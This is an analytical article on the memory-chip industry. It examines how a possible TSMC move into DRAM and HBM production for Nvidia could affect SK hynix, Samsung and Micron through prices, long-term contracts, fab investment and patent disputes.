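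SK hynix sold 17.6 trillion won of memory to Nvidia in the first half of 2026, according to TrendForce. That was about 50 per cent more than in an average half of 2025, when Nvidia accounted for 24 per cent of SK hynix's annual revenue of 97 trillion won. Nvidia's share has since fallen because sales to other customers, including cloud companies that design their own AI chips, grew faster. The share may recover as SK hynix ships more HBM4 for Vera Rubin.

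SK hynix also has little else to fall back on. DRAM brought in 77 per cent of its revenue in the first quarter and flash almost all the rest. In 2023, when memory prices collapsed, it lost 9.1 trillion won. Four months before the report about TSMC, SK hynix warned investors that customers might develop memory themselves. It is developing customised HBM with major customers to make itself harder to replace (박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "커스텀 HBM 중요해져…주요 고객과 프로젝트 진행"*).

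Samsung would lose less if Nvidia bought memory from TSMC. Its five largest customers in the first half were Alphabet, Amazon, Apple and two electronics distributors, Hong Kong Techtronics and Supreme Electronics. Together they accounted for about a quarter of its revenue, which includes phones and other products. Nvidia matters more to Samsung's plans than to its current sales, because Samsung has been taking HBM orders away from SK hynix and wants more.

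TSMC's entry could help Samsung's foundry. Alphabet, Amazon and Apple buy memory from Samsung and have TSMC make processors they design. In a shortage, Samsung could offer such customers more memory if they also gave its foundry some of their logic orders. Antitrust law might stop Samsung from forcing customers to buy both, but Samsung could still offer a discount or a more secure supply to those that did. TrendForce reported in March that Samsung's foundry plans to make 2-nanometre base dies for HBM5.

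Losing logic orders would quickly cancel TSMC's gain from memory. At ordinary prices, an established producer earns $2,750 of gross profit on a DRAM wafer, while TSMC earns about $12,000 on a 3-nanometre wafer. Even if TSMC matched an established producer's yield, its profit on 50,000 DRAM wafers a month would equal its profit on only about 11,500 3-nanometre wafers. Customers would not move that much work to Samsung's foundry until it improved, but they would have another reason to help it improve.

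Micron has the smallest share of the three in both DRAM and HBM, and no foundry business to offer customers. It is also the most exposed to competition for people and sites, because it makes much of its DRAM in Taiwan. Micron and TSMC both have large fabs in Taichung, so engineers could change employers without moving. TSMC's Hsu Kuo-chin used to run Micron's Taiwanese operations. Even without taking any secrets, TSMC could hurt Micron by hiring experienced engineers while Micron is fitting out its new Tongluo site, which might then open late or take longer to reach a good yield.

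Micron would have some protection in the United States, where customers and the government value an American memory maker. Its outstanding orders would also help it through the first years of new competition if customers honoured them.

### A special product for Nvidia or ordinary DRAM

The effect on the incumbents depends on what TSMC sells. Ordinary DRAM is largely interchangeable, so extra supply lowers the price for every producer. Memory designed for Nvidia's processors would not fit anyone else's, so it would directly replace only the HBM that Nvidia would otherwise have bought. The incumbents could use the wafers intended for that HBM to make other memory.

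An example shows how much ordinary DRAM this would release. Vera Rubin takes about 20.7 million gigabytes of HBM4 a month at the shipping rate of late 2026. Suppose TSMC replaced a fifth of that, and that each gigabyte of HBM takes the wafer area of four gigabytes of ordinary DRAM:

extra ordinary DRAM = 20.7 million × 0.2 × 4 = 16.6 million gigabytes a month

That is about 0.4 per cent of world DRAM output, enough to lower prices by 0.8 per cent at an elasticity of 0.5. Replacing all of Vera Rubin's HBM would add 1.9 per cent to output and lower prices by almost 4 per cent. A specialised product can therefore lower prices in the ordinary DRAM market, but only slightly.

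During the shortage, the incumbents could switch wafers to ordinary DRAM at little cost. 박 reports that SK hynix expects the profitability gap between HBM and ordinary DRAM to narrow significantly in 2027, because its new HBM prices reflect the value of HBM4. After the shortage, ordinary DRAM might earn much less than HBM. Losing Nvidia's orders would then hurt SK hynix even if it kept every fab full.

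Selling ordinary DRAM would do the most damage to the incumbents but would be the least attractive business for TSMC. TSMC would have to accept the market price without a guarantee from Nvidia, and with a newcomer's yield it would lose money in an ordinary year. A special product, for which Nvidia could guarantee a price, is more plausible. It would mostly threaten future HBM sales, particularly those of SK hynix.

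### TSMC as both supplier and competitor

TSMC has long promised not to compete with its customers. A memory maker that orders base dies has to tell TSMC how many it wants and when, which reveals much about its HBM plans. It also has to explain how the die connects to the DRAM above it. If TSMC made memory too, SK hynix would worry that this information might reach TSMC's memory engineers.

The base dies themselves bring TSMC little money. If HBM costs SK hynix 30 per cent of its selling price, and the dies make up a fifth of that cost, the upper estimate TrendForce reported, the most TSMC could have earned from them in the third quarter of 2026 is:

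$7.6 billion × 0.3 × 0.2 = $456 million

The true figure was lower, because SK hynix was still shipping more of the older HBM3E, whose base die it makes itself. TSMC was taking in more than $30 billion a quarter in late 2025, so it could afford to lose the base-die orders, but it can't finish Nvidia's processors without the HBM.

SK hynix would find it hard to put pressure on TSMC by withholding HBM from its packaging lines, because that HBM is sold to Nvidia, and withholding it would mean breaking with one of SK hynix's largest customers. TSMC could delay SK hynix's base dies, but Nvidia would then get less HBM, and TSMC, which also needs Nvidia's business, would package fewer processors.

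SK hynix is more likely to protect itself quietly. It could share its plans with TSMC later and in less detail, or prepare a second version of its base die for another foundry. The obvious alternatives are Samsung, its main competitor in memory, and Intel, which has much less experience making chips for other companies. Neither foundry would help with NVHBM if Nvidia insisted on TSMC's process. Samsung and Micron would have a similar problem once they bought base dies from TSMC.

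Apple once had this problem with Samsung, which made the iPhone's processors while selling competing phones. Apple sued Samsung in 2011, began moving its processors to TSMC in 2014 and used only TSMC for new ones from 2016. It kept buying memory and screens from Samsung. The case suggests that customers leave a supplier that competes with them, but slowly, and only for the parts they can buy elsewhere. SK hynix has worse alternatives to TSMC than Apple had to Samsung.

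TSMC could reassure its partners by putting its memory business into a separate company with its own staff and computer systems. It could also promise to make memory only for Nvidia, to Nvidia's design. SK hynix would still lose orders, but TSMC wouldn't compete with it for other customers. A joint project of the kind SK hynix has proposed for 3D DRAM would go further, because both companies would earn money from the new memory and neither would have to develop the other's expertise.

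### How the incumbents could respond

The incumbents' easiest response is to sign longer contracts, which they were already doing because of the shortage. SK hynix had long-term agreements with around ten customers in July, according to StorageNewsletter's *SK hynix* (2026), and with fourteen by the end of October. 권 and 박 report that the company is discussing extensions with some of these customers. Adding two or three years to the usual five would cover the period when TSMC would most need its first customers.

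Such contracts would hinder TSMC more in ordinary DRAM than in a special product, because Nvidia could leave room for TSMC in its own contracts. SK hynix also plans to keep only about half its capacity under long-term agreements, according to 董. Those agreements limit how far prices can move, which would protect some of its revenue from a new competitor until they expired.

The threat of entry could also speed up the incumbents' work on 3D DRAM. A company that already profits from flat DRAM gains little by replacing it. In 1962, the economist Kenneth Arrow identified this reluctance of established companies to replace their own products. If flat DRAM earns an incumbent 100 and layered DRAM would earn 120, switching is worth 20. If TSMC's layered chips would reduce flat DRAM's earnings to 70 and the incumbent's layered DRAM would still earn 120, switching is worth 50.

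The incumbents have shown little sign so far of changing their plans because of TSMC. In October, SK hynix still intended to use today's 6F² cell for as long as possible while developing both 4F² and 3D DRAM. It nearly doubled its research spending in the first half of 2026, to 6 trillion won, but that spending predates the report and covers all its products.

Samsung, SK hynix and Micron might build fewer fabs for the 2030s if they expected TSMC to take part of the market, or they might build more to leave TSMC less room. Economists have found that extra capacity discourages a newcomer only if the incumbents would use it after the newcomer arrived, as DRAM makers usually would.

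TSMC's possible entry gives them no reason to delay fabs planned for the next few years. At autumn 2026 prices, a converted fab with 50,000 wafers a month would earn back its $9.3 billion in about six months:

50,000 × $31,500 = $1.6 billion of gross profit a month

At ordinary prices, a fab would take about five and a half years to recover its cost. One that opens in 2028 could therefore recover most of its cost before TSMC's layered DRAM arrived, even if the boom ended immediately.

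The incumbents are investing more. Samsung and SK hynix spent 43.2 trillion won on chip facilities in the first half of 2026, 35 per cent more than a year earlier, and SK hynix plans another significant increase in 2027. SK hynix's US share sale in July raised $26.5 billion, according to Fortune (2026), almost three times the estimated cost of the converted fab. TSMC is rich, but it could not easily outspend the incumbents after this boom.

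SK hynix plans to build fab shells early and equip them as demand requires. This would be especially useful against a newcomer, because SK hynix could expand faster than a company that still had to start building. Equipment supply would still limit how fast it could expand. SK hynix says advanced equipment can take more than a year to arrive when demand is high, and TSMC would be ordering some of the same machines.

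Patent suits would probably come later, once TSMC had a product to sue over. Rambus, an American company that designed memory technology, began suing DRAM makers in 2000 and reached its last settlements with SK hynix and Micron only in 2013. The DRAM makers had few ways to countersue because Rambus made no memory chips. The incumbents do make chips, so TSMC could use its many patents to countersue them. An American import ban on TSMC's memory would also hurt Nvidia, which the incumbents want to keep as a customer. The incumbents would therefore probably use their patents to demand licence fees or access to TSMC's technology, and go to court only if talks failed.

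### What the threat alone could do

TSMC's entry can't lower prices until its memory reaches customers, in about 2032 for layered DRAM. The threat of entry could affect the incumbents' decisions earlier, but only if they believe it. SK hynix had settled its 2027 HBM prices and volumes with major customers by 28 October, nine days before The Information's report. Nvidia therefore could not have used the report in those talks, though it may still have been negotiating with other suppliers.

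The incumbents also have good reason to doubt the threat, because TSMC has publicly committed to logic and a paper study costs little. They would learn more if TSMC bought a plant, licensed a DRAM process, hired a large team of DRAM designers or ordered machines for making capacitors. Until then, they can extend contracts and keep fab shells ready, which would pay off even if TSMC never made memory.

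If TSMC took one of those steps, the incumbents might build more capacity for the 2030s and offer Nvidia better terms. Nvidia would then need TSMC's memory less, and TSMC would have less reason to finish the fab. Nvidia could still get much of what it wanted, but TSMC would bear the cost of the project unless Nvidia had agreed to pay it.
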